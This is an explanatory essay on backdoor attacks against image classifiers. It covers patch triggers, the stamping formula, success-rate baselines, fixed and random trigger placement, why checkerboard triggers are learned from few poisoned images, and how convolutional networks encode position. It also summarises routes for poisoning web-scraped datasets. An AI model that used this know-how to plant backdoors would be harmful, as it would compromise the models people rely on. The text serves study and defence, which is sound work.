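# Patch Triggers in Backdoored Image Classifiers: The Checkerboard Pattern and the Effect of Fixed or Random Placement

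## What a patch trigger is, and what fixed and random placement mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoor attack tampers with the program during training so that it still labels ordinary pictures correctly, but returns a label the attacker chose, the target class, whenever a secret trigger appears in the picture. The simplest trigger is a patch, a small visible block of pixels that replaces part of the image. It may be a plain white square, a yellow sticker or a checkerboard of alternating light and dark cells. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented the first widely cited attack of this kind.

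Anyone studying such a patch has to decide where to put it in the training images and, separately, where to put it in the images used to test the backdoor.

### How a few examples plant a backdoor

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A greyscale image 28 pixels wide and 28 high is 784 numbers, each from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three such grids. The classifier is a formula that turns these numbers into a probability for each class and outputs the most probable one. The formula has adjustable parameters, which in a neural network are called weights and often number in the millions. Training uses a large set of images with known labels. A loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from those labels, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The classifier learns to use whatever pixel features lower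 the loss, without anyone specifying what a stop sign, for example, looks like.

Suppose a few hundred training images have the same white square in one corner and are all labeled "0", although they show other digits. In those images, only the square predicts the assigned label. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, write the attacked training as a sum of two losses, one over the clean examples and one over the poisoned ones. A model can make both losses small by using the shapes to classify images without the square and predicting "0" whenever the square is present.

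Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran almost exactly this experiment. They took 8,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stamped a 3×3 white square into the bottom-right corner of some of them and relabelled those as class 0. With 5% of the images poisoned, roughly 400, a logistic regression classifier (a much simpler model than a neural network) assigned 98.56% of the test images with the square to class 0. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 90.10%, against 90.05% for the same model trained on clean data, so checking ordinary accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

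The attacker needs a way to tamper with the training data, and web scraping offers one. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Open Images, which has about 9 million samples from sources that nobody can realistically vet. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two methods, changing the content at web addresses whose domains have expired and editing crowd-sourced pages such as Wikipedia's just before someone takes a snapshot of them. Gu and colleagues considered a more powerful attacker, the outside firm that a customer pays to train the model. That firm can add images, change the training settings or even set the weights by hand, as long as the finished model passes the customer's accuracy check.

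### The stamping formula

Putting a patch on an image takes one line of arithmetic. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, give it in symbols; in words it is

poisoned image = (1 − mask) × image + mask × trigger

The image, the mask and the trigger are grids of the same size, and the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. The mask holds a 1 where the patch covers the picture and a 0 everywhere else. Here is a 4×4 greyscale image that receives a 2×2 checkerboard in its bottom-right corner:

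```
image                mask         trigger              poisoned image
 90  95 100 100      0 0 0 0        0   0   0   0       90  95 100 100
 90  95 100 105      0 0 0 0        0   0   0   0       90  95 100 105
 85  90 110 120      0 0 1 1        0   0 255   0       85  90 255   0
 80  90 115 130      0 0 1 1        0   0   0 255       80  90   0 255
```

For the pixel in the third row and third column, the formula gives (1 − 1) × 110 + 1 × 255 = 255, so a white cell replaces the grey. Its right-hand neighbour becomes (1 − 1) × 120 + 1 × 0 = 0, a black cell. The top-left pixel keeps its value, since (1 − 0) × 90 + 0 × 0 = 90. The trigger grid holds a 0 at the top left as well as in the black cells, so only the mask determines which of these pixels turn black and which stay unchanged.

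The mask can also take values between 0 and 1, which makes the patch translucent. At 0.5, the first of those pixels would become 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 255 = 182.5, a pale grey that keeps part of the original image. Patches below are opaque unless otherwise stated. Shifting the mask and the trigger together moves the patch.

### Success rates and what to compare them with

Two figures describe the result of an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, exclude images whose true class is the target from the ASR, as do Khan and Abusaqer. Without this restriction, a model that ignored the patch and labelled every image correctly would still have an ASR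 of 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class.

ASR measures how often a model assigns patched images to the attacker's target class, which can differ from the accuracy the model loses when the patch appears. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Given patched images from the class under attack, the network chose the true label 12.96% of the time and the target 85.27% of the time. It assigned the remaining 2% or so to other classes, and these errors don't count towards ASR.

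The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that consists of poisoned examples. Papers differ slightly in how they count it. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies to the data and kept the originals, so a nominal rate of 10% means 10 poisoned examples in every 110, or 9.1% of the final set. Two attacks with the same poisoning rate are also not necessarily comparable. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1%, varied the size of the dataset, and found no consistent trend in the attack success rate (ASR). *Narcissus* (2022), a paper about attacks that use very few poisoned examples, reports that a BadNets-style patch at a rate of 0.05% reached an ASR of 88.12% on CIFAR-10 (25 poisoned images) but 0.39% on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset (50 poisoned images).

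Those results came from dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples to the target class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels. This suits an attacker who can plant pictures on the web but can't control how the victim labels them, and the examples look less odd to a human checker, but the attack is much harder. With the same patch and the same 25 CIFAR-10 images, *Narcissus* reports 88.12% for the dirty-label version and 2.60% for the clean-label one. This is probably because the model can learn to classify a correctly labelled bird from the bird itself, without using the patch.

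Whether 2.60% indicates a weak backdoor or none depends on how often an unpoisoned model assigns triggered images to the target class, since any classifier will sometimes do so by mistake. For CIFAR-10, the unpoisoned figure in the same comparison was 0.44%, which is about a sixth of the clean-label result and hardly matters next to 88.12%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the dirty-label attack reached 0.39% against a baseline of 0.13%, but each average comes from only three runs, too few to conclude from this difference that there is a backdoor.

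Baselines are not always this small. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on photographs of traffic signs, the square alone lowered the accuracy of a network trained on clean data from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network fell to 1.3%, so the attack clearly worked, but not all of that drop was due to the backdoor. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022) reports a related check with faces. Models trained on clean data mistook the attacker's unpatched photographs for the target person about as often as one of the poisoned models did. The right control for an ASR is the same patch, in the same place, on a model trained on clean data. Low success rates are hard to interpret in a paper that omits this control.

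A patch can also have a very high baseline. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed patterns that make an ordinary, untampered classifier output a class of the attacker's choice. These adversarial patches exploit weaknesses that remain after normal training, so the attacker has to search for a pattern that works on the model. A backdoor attacker can choose nearly any pattern, because poisoned training teaches the model to respond to it, but first needs access to the training data or the training run. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models" and expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed, because networks are supposed to be able to treat inputs with a particular property differently.

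The distinction is less clear when attackers also optimise the trigger. *Narcissus* computes a faint pattern over the whole image that pushes a stand-in model towards predicting the target class, then poisons the training data with it. Because such a pattern may also work on an unpoisoned model, testing it on one as a baseline matters far more than it does for an arbitrary white square.

### Location, appearance and the four placements

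An experimenter can change a trigger's location without changing its appearance, and vice versa. Li and colleagues define both using the smallest box that covers every pixel where the mask is above zero. The location is the position of the box's bottom-right pixel, and the appearance is the colour values and arrangement of the masked pixels inside the box. In the 4×4 example, the location is row 4, column 4, and the appearance is a 2×2 checkerboard. Shifting the checkerboard one pixel to the left changes only its location, while swapping black and white changes only its appearance.

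A patch w pixels wide and h high can be placed at (W − w + 1) × (H − h + 1) positions in an image W wide and H high. The toy checkerboard has 3 × 3 = 9 positions. A 3×3 patch in a 32×32 image, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, has 30 × 30 = 900, and a 16×16 patch in a 224×224 image has 209 × 209 = 43,681. Three hundred poisoned images with randomly placed patches would cover less than 0.7% of those 43,681 positions, even if no two patches shared a position. Neighbouring positions overlap heavily, though, so how much this sparse coverage weakens the attack depends on whether the network responds to a slightly shifted patch as it does to the original.

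Fixed placement puts the patch at the same position in every image, while random placement draws a new position for each image. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), which attacks models trained on captioned web images, calls fixed placement "consistent" and puts the patch in the upper left corner. Placement can be chosen separately for training and testing, which gives four combinations.

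| Training placement | Test placement | What the ASR measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Whether the backdoor works at one chosen position, usually the trained one |
| Fixed | Random | How well a backdoor learned at one position carries over to the rest of the image, on average |
| Random | Fixed | Whether training on scattered positions is enough for one particular spot |
| Random | Random | Average reliability when the patch may turn up anywhere |

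Khan and Abusaqer's experiment belongs in the first row, as does the main backdoor test by Carlini and Terzis, who state that the patch was in the upper left corner both in the poisoned examples and at evaluation. The first row needs care because a fixed test position can still differ from the training position. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests with the patch at random locations, but it does not fit the table well because its poisoned training images do not show the patch. Random placement has been the exception. Of the six earlier attacks for which Abad and colleagues list a trigger location, five used only corners, edges or the centre.

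An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the reader knows where the patch was placed in both training and testing. Suppose a network is trained on 32×32 images with a 3×3 patch always in the bottom-right corner, and the patch always works there and at any position up to two pixels away horizontally and vertically, but nowhere else. From the corner the patch can only move up and to the left, so it works at 3 × 3 = 9 of the 900 possible positions. The ASR would be 100% when tested at the trained corner and about 1% when tested at random positions. This example is only slightly simplified. Li and colleagues saw the ASR drop from 100% to below 50% when they moved a patch by two or three pixels at test time.

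A patch described as fixed can still appear in different positions. Many training programs randomly crop or mirror each image to add variety to the data, and Schwarzschild and colleagues do this to the poisoned images too. Cropping shifts a patch that is already in the image by a few pixels, and mirroring moves it to the other side, so the network trains on more positions than the attacker chose. A patch can also be fixed relative to an object rather than to the whole image. Gu and colleagues put their stickers at the bottom of each traffic sign and scaled them to the sign's size. Because the signs appeared at different places and sizes in the photographs, the trigger's location varied from one image to the next under the definition of Li and colleagues.

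## The checkerboard pattern, its origin and why it is easy to learn

A backdoor attacker can use almost any pattern as a trigger, but many researchers use a checkerboard. Carlini and Terzis call theirs "the standard checkerboard backdoor" and credit it to Gu and colleagues, who experimented with handwritten digits in 2017.

### The digit triggers in BadNets

In those experiments, Gu and colleagues tried two triggers on MNIST, both in the bottom-right corner. One was a single bright pixel, and the other was "a pattern of bright pixels", which they show in a picture without listing its coordinates. They do not mention a checkerboard when they describe the experiments. Their introduction gives a small "x" in the corner as an example of a trigger.

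The "x" may explain the later name. On a 3×3 grid, with 1 for a bright pixel and 0 for a dark one, it looks like this:

```
1 0 1
0 1 0
1 0 1
```

This is also a 3×3 checkerboard. MNIST digits are white on black, so the attacker only has to brighten five pixels because the other four are already black. However, the written description is not enough to confirm that the experiments used exactly this pattern. Putting a black-and-white checkerboard on colour photographs also extends the idea, because the attacker then has to paint the dark cells too.

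Gu and colleagues chose the corner because they had found it was always dark in the clean images, which meant no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. Under that condition, even the simplest trigger, a single pixel, worked. They tried it with all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, and the worst of the 90 networks missed the attacker's label on only 0.09% of triggered images, so a more elaborate pattern could hardly have done better.

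The first layer of the network seems to have been enough to recognise either trigger. It had 16 filters, each a 5×5 grid of weights. The network applies each filter at every position in the image, and the output is high where the pixels match the weights. Gu and colleagues examined one network for the single pixel and one for the pattern, and both had filters that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger.

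The trigger's appearance made little difference on traffic signs either. Besides the yellow square, Gu and colleagues tried a picture of a bomb and one of a flower. The backdoored networks classified stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time with the square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. But in both experiments the attacker changed the labels and controlled the whole training run, which is about the easiest case for any trigger.

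### Checkerboards after 2017

Later researchers used checkerboards in two different forms. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) includes a faint "chessboard" among its six test patterns, alongside a cross, a square and an L. The chessboard slightly brightens exactly one of any two neighbouring pixels, so it spreads across the picture without hiding any of it. Carlini and Terzis instead used an opaque 16×16-pixel patch and also varied its size.

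*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares a square, a checkerboard and a random patch as triggers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It also searches backdoored networks for patterns that activate the backdoor. Some of the images it reconstructed from SVHN networks with a checkerboard backdoor contained checkerboards in random colours. This suggests that those networks had learned the alternation of the cells more firmly than their exact colours, though the evidence is weak because it comes from a handful of pictures.

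None of this explains why the pattern should be a checkerboard, and much of its popularity is probably due to habit. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier researchers, including Carlini and Terzis, specified the pattern by hand rather than deriving it from a principle.

### A detector that needs both black and white

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) did explain their choice of trigger in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. They studied an attacker who hides the backdoor in the code that defines the network's layers, where it survives even if the victim retrains the network from scratch. An extra connection carries the original image to a late layer, where a few lines of ordinary-looking arithmetic test for the trigger and, if it is present, add large numbers that ruin the prediction.

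Their first version tests for a 3×3 block of white pixels. With pixel values rescaled to run from −1 for black to 1 for white, it computes (e^pixel − 1)^10 for every pixel. White gives about 224, mid-grey gives 0, and a light grey of 0.5 gives only about 0.01, so almost only white pixels produce large values. The next step replaces each value with the smallest value in the 3×3 region around it, so the result is large only where all nine pixels are white.

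The attacker's patch passes this test, but so does any white area in an ordinary photograph. These false alarms lower the network's accuracy, which might make the user suspicious. They also cause errors on the training images, so training tends to counteract the backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore switched to a 3×3 checkerboard and a second detector. This detector runs the same calculation on the image and on its negative, averages each result over a 3×3 region, and multiplies the two averages. The product is large only if the region contains both white and black.

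With the first detector's settings, a 3×3 checkerboard with five white cells scores about 12,400, and a solid white block scores about 2.3. However, an average does not depend on how the cells are arranged. Two white columns next to a black one, as at the edge of a black letter on white paper, score about 11,200. The argument therefore supports a trigger with black and white close together, of which a checkerboard is only one example.

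The checkerboard worked well in their tests on CIFAR-10, where they put it in the bottom-left corner. They trained 50 models for each attack and reported the one with the strongest backdoor among those that still did well on clean images. The patch cut the accuracy of the network with the architectural backdoor from 80.2% to 10.0%, which is chance for ten classes. Ordinary data poisoning with the same checkerboard did equally well, lowering accuracy from 81.2% to 10.1%. The patch also lowered the accuracy of a network without any backdoor by 3.6 percentage points, from 81.4% to 77.8%. Since these are the best of 50 attempts, they show what an attacker who can pick the finished model might achieve, and typical attacks could be weaker.

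### Why alternation stands out in a photograph

When a backdoor is planted through the data, the network has to learn the trigger from the poisoned examples, and there is little pressure to do so when their labels are correct. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) dealt with this by altering the poisoned images so that their real content became hard to classify, which made the trigger easier to learn by comparison. Yang and colleagues instead left the content alone and tried to work out which trigger would stand out most.

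Their trigger is a faint overlay on the whole image, and it follows the formula

triggered image = image + strength × pattern

The pattern assigns each pixel a number between −1 and 1. At a strength of 10/255, a pixel with +1 becomes 10 steps brighter on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a pixel with −1 becomes 10 steps darker. For example, a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 changes a row of pixels with the values 90, 95, 100 and 100 to 100, 85, 110 and 90, which a viewer would hardly notice.

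Yang and colleagues measure how much a pattern stands out by its separability, the shift it causes relative to how much images vary anyway. To compute it, take some weighted sum of an image's pixel values. Adding the trigger shifts the average of this sum. Square the shift and divide it by the variance of the sum among clean images plus its variance among triggered images. The separability is the largest value this ratio can reach for any choice of weights, a quantity that statisticians call the maximum Fisher discriminant ratio. Adding the same pattern to every image moves them all equally and leaves their variance unchanged, so the result simplifies to

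separability = (strength² / 2) × patternᵀ Σ⁻¹ pattern

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together across images. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives a high score to changes that rarely occur naturally.

An example with two neighbouring pixels shows the effect. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so when one is bright, the other usually is too. Their sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. If the attacker brightens both pixels by s, the sum shifts by 2s, and the separability is 4s² / (3.8 + 3.8), or about 0.53s². If the attacker brightens one and darkens the other by s, the difference shifts by 2s, and the separability is 4s² / (0.2 + 0.2) = 10s². Both triggers change each pixel by the same amount, but the second is 19 times as separable because neighbouring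 pixels rarely differ like that without a trigger.

Estimating Σ requires images, and Yang and colleagues wanted a trigger that an attacker could design without any. So they replaced Σ⁻¹ with a general assumption about photographs: a pixel usually resembles the pixels directly above, below, left and right of it. They also required the pattern to be identical in all three colour channels, so that it changes brightness and not hue. The task is then to choose a value g for each pixel, between −1 and 1, that makes the following as large as possible:

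λ Σ (g_i − g_j)² + β Σ g_i²

The first sum runs over all pairs of direct neighbours and the second over all pixels, while λ and β are positive constants. The first term rewards differences between neighbours. The second rewards using the full strength at every pixel, and Yang and colleagues added it so that every possible change to the image affects the total.

The solution needs no calculus. Two values between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so no pair can contribute more than 4 to the first sum, and no pixel can contribute more than 1 to the second. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere at once. With rows u and columns v counted from zero, it is

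g = (−1)^(u+v)

A step to a direct neighbour changes u + v by one, which flips the sign. No other pattern does as well, except the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped, because fixing the sign of one pixel determines the signs of its neighbours, and so on across the grid. The values of λ and β don't matter as long as both are positive.

### The calculation on a 3×3 grid

Here are three patterns on a small grid, with + for 1 and − for −1:

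```
checkerboard     horizontal stripes     solid square
  + - +               + + +                + + +
  - + -               - - -                + + +
  + - +               + + +                + + +
```

The grid has 12 pairs of direct neighbours, six horizontal and six vertical. In the checkerboard all 12 pairs differ by 2, so the neighbour term is 12 × 4 = 48. In the striped pattern only the six vertical pairs differ, which gives 6 × 4 = 24. The solid square has no differing pairs and gets 0. The second sum is 9 for all three patterns, since every value is 1 or −1. The full scores are 48λ + 9β, 24λ + 9β and 9β.

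The ranking depends on which pixels count as neighbours. Yang and colleagues also consider the case where diagonal pairs count, each with a weight η relative to a direct pair. A 3×3 grid has eight diagonal pairs. In a checkerboard, both pixels of a diagonal pair have the same sign, so its score stays at 48. In the stripes, all eight pairs differ, which raises their score to 24 + 32η. Stripes therefore score higher once η exceeds 0.75, and on a 32×32 grid the threshold falls to about 0.52. The checkerboard is the best pattern under one reasonable model of photographs, but stripes would be best under a somewhat different one. The derivation also does not include a neural network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat what a network actually learns as a question for experiment.

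### Different patterns with twenty poisoned images

They used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. In each run they added one pattern at a strength of 10/255 to 20 of the 50,000 training images, all from the target class and correctly labelled. They then added the same pattern at the same strength to test images from the other nine classes. The success rates below are averages over five runs. The middle column applies the neighbour term from the formula to a 32×32 grid.

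| Pattern | Neighbour term | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel checkerboard | 7,936 | 95.72% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 84.01% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | 3,840 | 33.93% |
| Salt-and-pepper (each pixel randomly +1 or −1) | about 3,968 | 4.15% |
| Random noise (any value from −1 to 1, separately in each colour) | about 1,320 per colour | 0.64% |

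A clean model assigned 5.20% of the images with the checkerboard to the target class, so nearly all of the 95.72% comes from the poisoning. That baseline applies only to the checkerboard, and another pattern could have a higher or lower one. The 4.15% for salt-and-pepper is therefore not evidence of a backdoor.

The theory correctly predicts that the checkerboard ranks first, but its predictions for the other patterns are much less accurate. On average, half of all neighbouring pairs differ in a salt-and-pepper pattern, which gives it the same neighbour term as stripes. Yet stripes succeeded on 58% to 84% of images and salt-and-pepper on 4%. The formula also treats vertical and horizontal stripes alike, although their success rates differ by more than 25 points. Contrast between neighbours evidently matters less than the formula implies, or something else matters as well. Regularity may be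 another factor. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so a single filter tuned to alternating pixels responds to the checkerboard across the whole image, while a random pattern has no repeating unit for a filter to match. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

The results for two further patterns fit the theory better, at least in part. Yang and colleagues estimated the covariance matrix from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and searched for a pattern with high separability, without the assumption about neighbours. When they required the same pattern in all three colour channels, the search produced an irregular pattern close to a checkerboard, with an ASR of 93.48%. The assumption about neighbours therefore seems to describe real photographs well enough for this purpose. When they let the colour channels vary separately, the ASR fell to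 10.23%. This is evidence against separability as a guide to what networks learn, since removing a restriction cannot lower the highest separability available. The search was not guaranteed to find the best pattern in either case, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Yang and colleagues had restricted the pattern to changes in brightness because they expected changes of hue to be a less stable cue for networks, and the result is consistent with this.

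Cell size also matters. Doubling the cells' width and height cut the ASR from 95.72% to 33.93%, even though the pattern was still a perfect checkerboard. For this faint trigger, "checkerboard" is therefore too vague a description, and the success rate for one-pixel cells is little guide to the rate for larger ones. However, strong blurring wipes out one-pixel cells.

The main result held for other target classes but less well for other networks. The ASR ranged from 90.35% to 96.78% across the ten CIFAR-10 target classes, and a single poisoned image gave 74.41%. But for ViT-Small, a transformer, which divides the image into tiles and does not rely on sliding filters as convolutional networks do, 20 poisoned images gave only 35.77%, and 100 gave 53.58%. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 offers. Transformer accuracy on clean images was also lower, which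 fits that explanation.

Yang and colleagues also tried the checkerboard on other kinds of photograph. On aligned celebrity portraits, poisoning 20 of 162,770 images gave an ASR of 100%. On 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, the ASR was 83.76%, even though they raised the trigger strength to 16/255 and poisoned 520 images, 40% of the target class. They think the trigger stood out against the portraits' smooth backgrounds, which would fit the idea that the checkerboard is easy to learn because it contrasts with natural variation. The two datasets also differ in resolution and number of classes, so the comparison only weakly supports this explanation.

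A good pattern helps most when there are few poisoned examples. Yang and colleagues compared their checkerboard with SIG, an older clean-label attack that overlays smooth light and dark waves. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images at a strength of 10/255, SIG had an ASR of 0.36%, 95 points below the checkerboard. In a separate comparison with 500 poisoned images, SIG reached 92.5% using its own published settings, 7.5 points below the checkerboard's 100% at 16/255. The settings changed along with the number of images, so the extra examples don't account for all of SIG's improvement.

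### From a faint overlay to an opaque patch

Yang and colleagues tested a faint pattern that covers the whole image, using correctly labeled images. Applying their result to an opaque patch in one corner is an inference that calls for caution for several reasons.

The derivation relies on adding the trigger to the image, which preserves the differences between images. An opaque patch replaces the pixels and removes all variation underneath it, so the simplified formula for separability no longer holds. An opaque patch also has much higher contrast. At a strength of 10/255, an added pattern changes the difference between two neighbouring pixels by 20 steps out of 255, which the texture of a photograph can easily hide. In an opaque checkerboard, neighbouring black and white cells differ by the full 255 steps, and even a solid white square has a sharp outline against most backgrounds. Arrangement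 may therefore matter a great deal for a barely visible trigger but very little for an obvious one.

The choice of pattern hardly mattered in Souri and colleagues' attack, which used opaque patches. Their main CIFAR-10 experiment used one fixed 8×8 patch of random colours and reached an ASR of 85.27%. When they repeated the experiment 24 times with a newly generated random patch each time, the average ASR was 82.05%.

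Their method differs from that of Yang and colleagues, and the difference probably explains much of the disagreement. The training images never show the patch. The attacker first trains a stand-in network on clean data and calculates the direction in which its weights would have to move for it to assign patched images to the target class. The attacker then picks the 500 training images from the target class that most influence training, and alters each pixel by at most 16/255 until ordinary training on these images pushes the weights in nearly that direction. During this process, the attacker retrains the stand-in network four times on the altered images to keep the calculation up to date.

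Souri and colleagues calculate the alterations from the patch the attacker has chosen, so a different patch produces different alterations. These can make up for a pattern that would otherwise be hard to learn. Yang and colleagues made no such adjustment, and their network had to learn the pattern itself from 20 images. Souri and colleagues also used 25 times as many poisoned images.

Their comparison is less precise than the two averages suggest. The standard error of the 82.05% is 5.80 points over 24 runs, so single runs typically differed from the average by about 28 points. Some of this spread comes from the classes, since every run also used a new random pair of source and target classes. The main result has a similar standard error, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of 15 points between the patches. It also compared random patches only with another random patch.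 It didn't test a checkerboard or a plain square, and the patterns that did well in the test by Yang and colleagues were the regular ones.

For an opaque patch with changed labels and hundreds of poisoned examples, the pattern probably matters little. A single pixel was enough on MNIST, and on traffic signs a yellow square did almost as well as a flower. A checkerboard is more likely to help when the attacker can plant only a few examples or can't change their labels, or when the photographs contain many plain white areas that a network could confuse with a white square. To measure how much it helps, an experimenter would have to train the same network with a white square, a checkerboard and a random patch, all opaque, the same size and in the same place, using so few poisoned images that the weaker patterns start to fail.

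## Why a network may or may not tie a patch to its position

Suppose every poisoned image has its checkerboard in the bottom-right corner. The network could learn that a checkerboard in that corner means the target class, or that a checkerboard anywhere does. Both rules fit the poisoned images equally well, so the training loss differs between them only if clean images contain something like a checkerboard elsewhere, in which case the first rule gives fewer false alarms. Which rule the network learns, or what mixture of the two, therefore depends largely on its architecture and on how the training program processes the images.

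### One filter for every position

Convolutional networks lean towards the broad rule. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, multiplying its weights by the pixels underneath and adding up the products. Here is a filter with the weights 1, −1 and 1 on a row of eight pixels, and then on the same row with its pattern moved one pixel to the right:

```
             pixels               filter output
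original     0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0      1 -1  2 -1  1  0
shifted      0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0      0  1 -1  2 -1  1
```

The output moves one place to the right and is otherwise the same. This property is called translation equivariance, which means that shifting the image and then filtering it gives the same result as filtering it and then shifting the output. If the network then keeps only the largest output, it gets 2 in both cases. That number is translation invariant because the shift does not change it. A network with only these two steps could not learn the narrow rule.

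### What happens at the edges

Most networks surround images with zeros so that the output of a layer is as large as its input. This padding can reveal position. For example, suppose a filter subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour. If a uniform grey row, 5 5 5 5 5 5, has a zero to its left, the filter outputs 5 0 0 0 0 0, with a signal only at the left edge. A later filter can combine this signal with the response to a checkerboard to detect a checkerboard near the left edge. Every further layer carries the edge signal deeper into the image.

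Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks exploit such boundary effects. Leaving out the padding doesn't solve the problem. Without padding, a 3×3 filter covers an interior pixel in nine of its positions but a corner pixel in only one. With a one-pixel border of zeros, it covers the corner pixel in four. In both cases, the filter never applies some of its weights to pixels at the edge, so the same pattern can produce a different response there. A border wide enough for the filter to apply every weight to every pixel removes the imbalance.

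In tests, even a network with one convolutional layer could learn which corner a patch was in, and ResNet-18 could read a location 128 pixels from the border. Another test used two classes that differed in whether a red square stood to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, one class always appeared at the top and the other at the bottom. The network's accuracy was 100% on test images with the same arrangement and 0.2% when the two classes swapped places, so it had relied on position and ignored the order of the colours. A backdoor is a less extreme case, because every image has a bottom-right corner and the network still has to detect the patch to identify a poisoned image.

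Networks trained for ordinary classification also contain position information. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two such networks and trained a small extra layer to estimate each point's horizontal position from their internal outputs. The correlation between estimated and true positions was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, but only 0.012 when the extra layer worked directly on the photographs. For VGG16, the correlation rose to 0.873 on a blank white image, so the information did not come from the picture's content. The correlation was 0.101 using only VGG16's first block and 0.657 using only its deepest, which is consistent with a signal that spreads inwards from the edges.

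Removing the zero padding from VGG16 cut the correlation from 0.742 to 0.381. But the network had been trained with padding, so part of the drop may reflect general damage. Islam, Kowal and colleagues concluded in a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), that a network without padding cannot encode position, which is hard to reconcile with Kayhan and van Gemert's argument. Lin, Tseng and colleagues accept in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2023) that padding encodes position, but they consider the earlier measures of its strength unreliable. I would put little weight on the exact correlations. A classifier also does not necessarily use all the position information it contains.

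### Strides, pooling and the final layers

Many layers use a stride of 2, moving their filters two pixels at a time to save computation. In the example above, a stride of 2 keeps every second output. The original row gives 1 2 1 and the shifted row gives 0 −1 −1, so a shift of one pixel removes the strong response. Max pooling, which keeps the larger output of each neighbouring pair, gives 1 2 1 for both rows. Pooling can therefore leave the output unchanged after a small shift that would change it under a stride, though not for every shift.

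A network's last layers have more effect on whether it ties a patch to its position. VGG16's convolutional layers end with a 7×7 map for each of 512 filters. The network flattens these maps into one list and passes it to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every entry. These layers therefore apply different weights to the response to a checkerboard at the top left than to the same response at the bottom right, and training one set of weights does not train the other. ResNets instead use global average pooling, which averages each filter's map into a single number.

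*CNNs Can Learn To Be Invariant To Translation* cites five reports in which networks trained on objects at one location performed at chance at others, and one in which global average pooling made VGG16 perfectly invariant to translation. But pooling doesn't guarantee invariance. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed CIFAR-10 photographs in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 with global average pooling to name the cell. It was right every time, even with 49 cells. Different filters can respond to different places, so their averages can reveal the location. The experiment shows that such a network can learn location when training explicitly rewards it, but backdoor training may not reward it.

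The training method can make the final layers even more important. Abad and colleagues study transfer learning, in which the victim typically freezes the convolutional layers of an existing network and trains only the fully connected ones. If those layers take a flattened feature map as input, everything the network learns about the patch goes into weights tied to positions.

### Five hundred poisoned images, two simple models

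A toy comparison shows the disadvantage of separate weights. A 3×3 patch has 900 possible positions in a 32×32 image. A linear model gives each pixel its own weight and adds up the weighted pixels. Early in training, each poisoned image adds roughly one copy of the patch to the weights at the patch's position. A second model slides a single 3×3 filter over the image and pools the results globally, so every poisoned image changes the same nine weights, wherever the patch appears.

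| Model | 500 images, fixed placement | 500 images, random placement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each position | 500 lessons at one position, none aimed at the other 899 | About 0.56 lessons per position |
| Shared filter with global pooling | 500 lessons that apply everywhere | 500 lessons that apply everywhere |

If 500 patched training images are spread at random over 900 positions, each position receives an average of 0.56 images, and about 57% of the positions would receive none. When the network applies the same filter at every position, placement makes no difference.

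Neighbouring positions overlap, so the linear model's results also depend on the patch's pattern. If white counts as +1, black as −1 and the background as 0, then after one training example a white 3×3 patch scores 9 at the trained position, 6 when it moves one pixel sideways and 3 when it moves two. A checkerboard scores 9, −6 and 3. Moving the checkerboard by one pixel swaps light and dark wherever the old and new positions overlap, so the patch lowers the target class's score.

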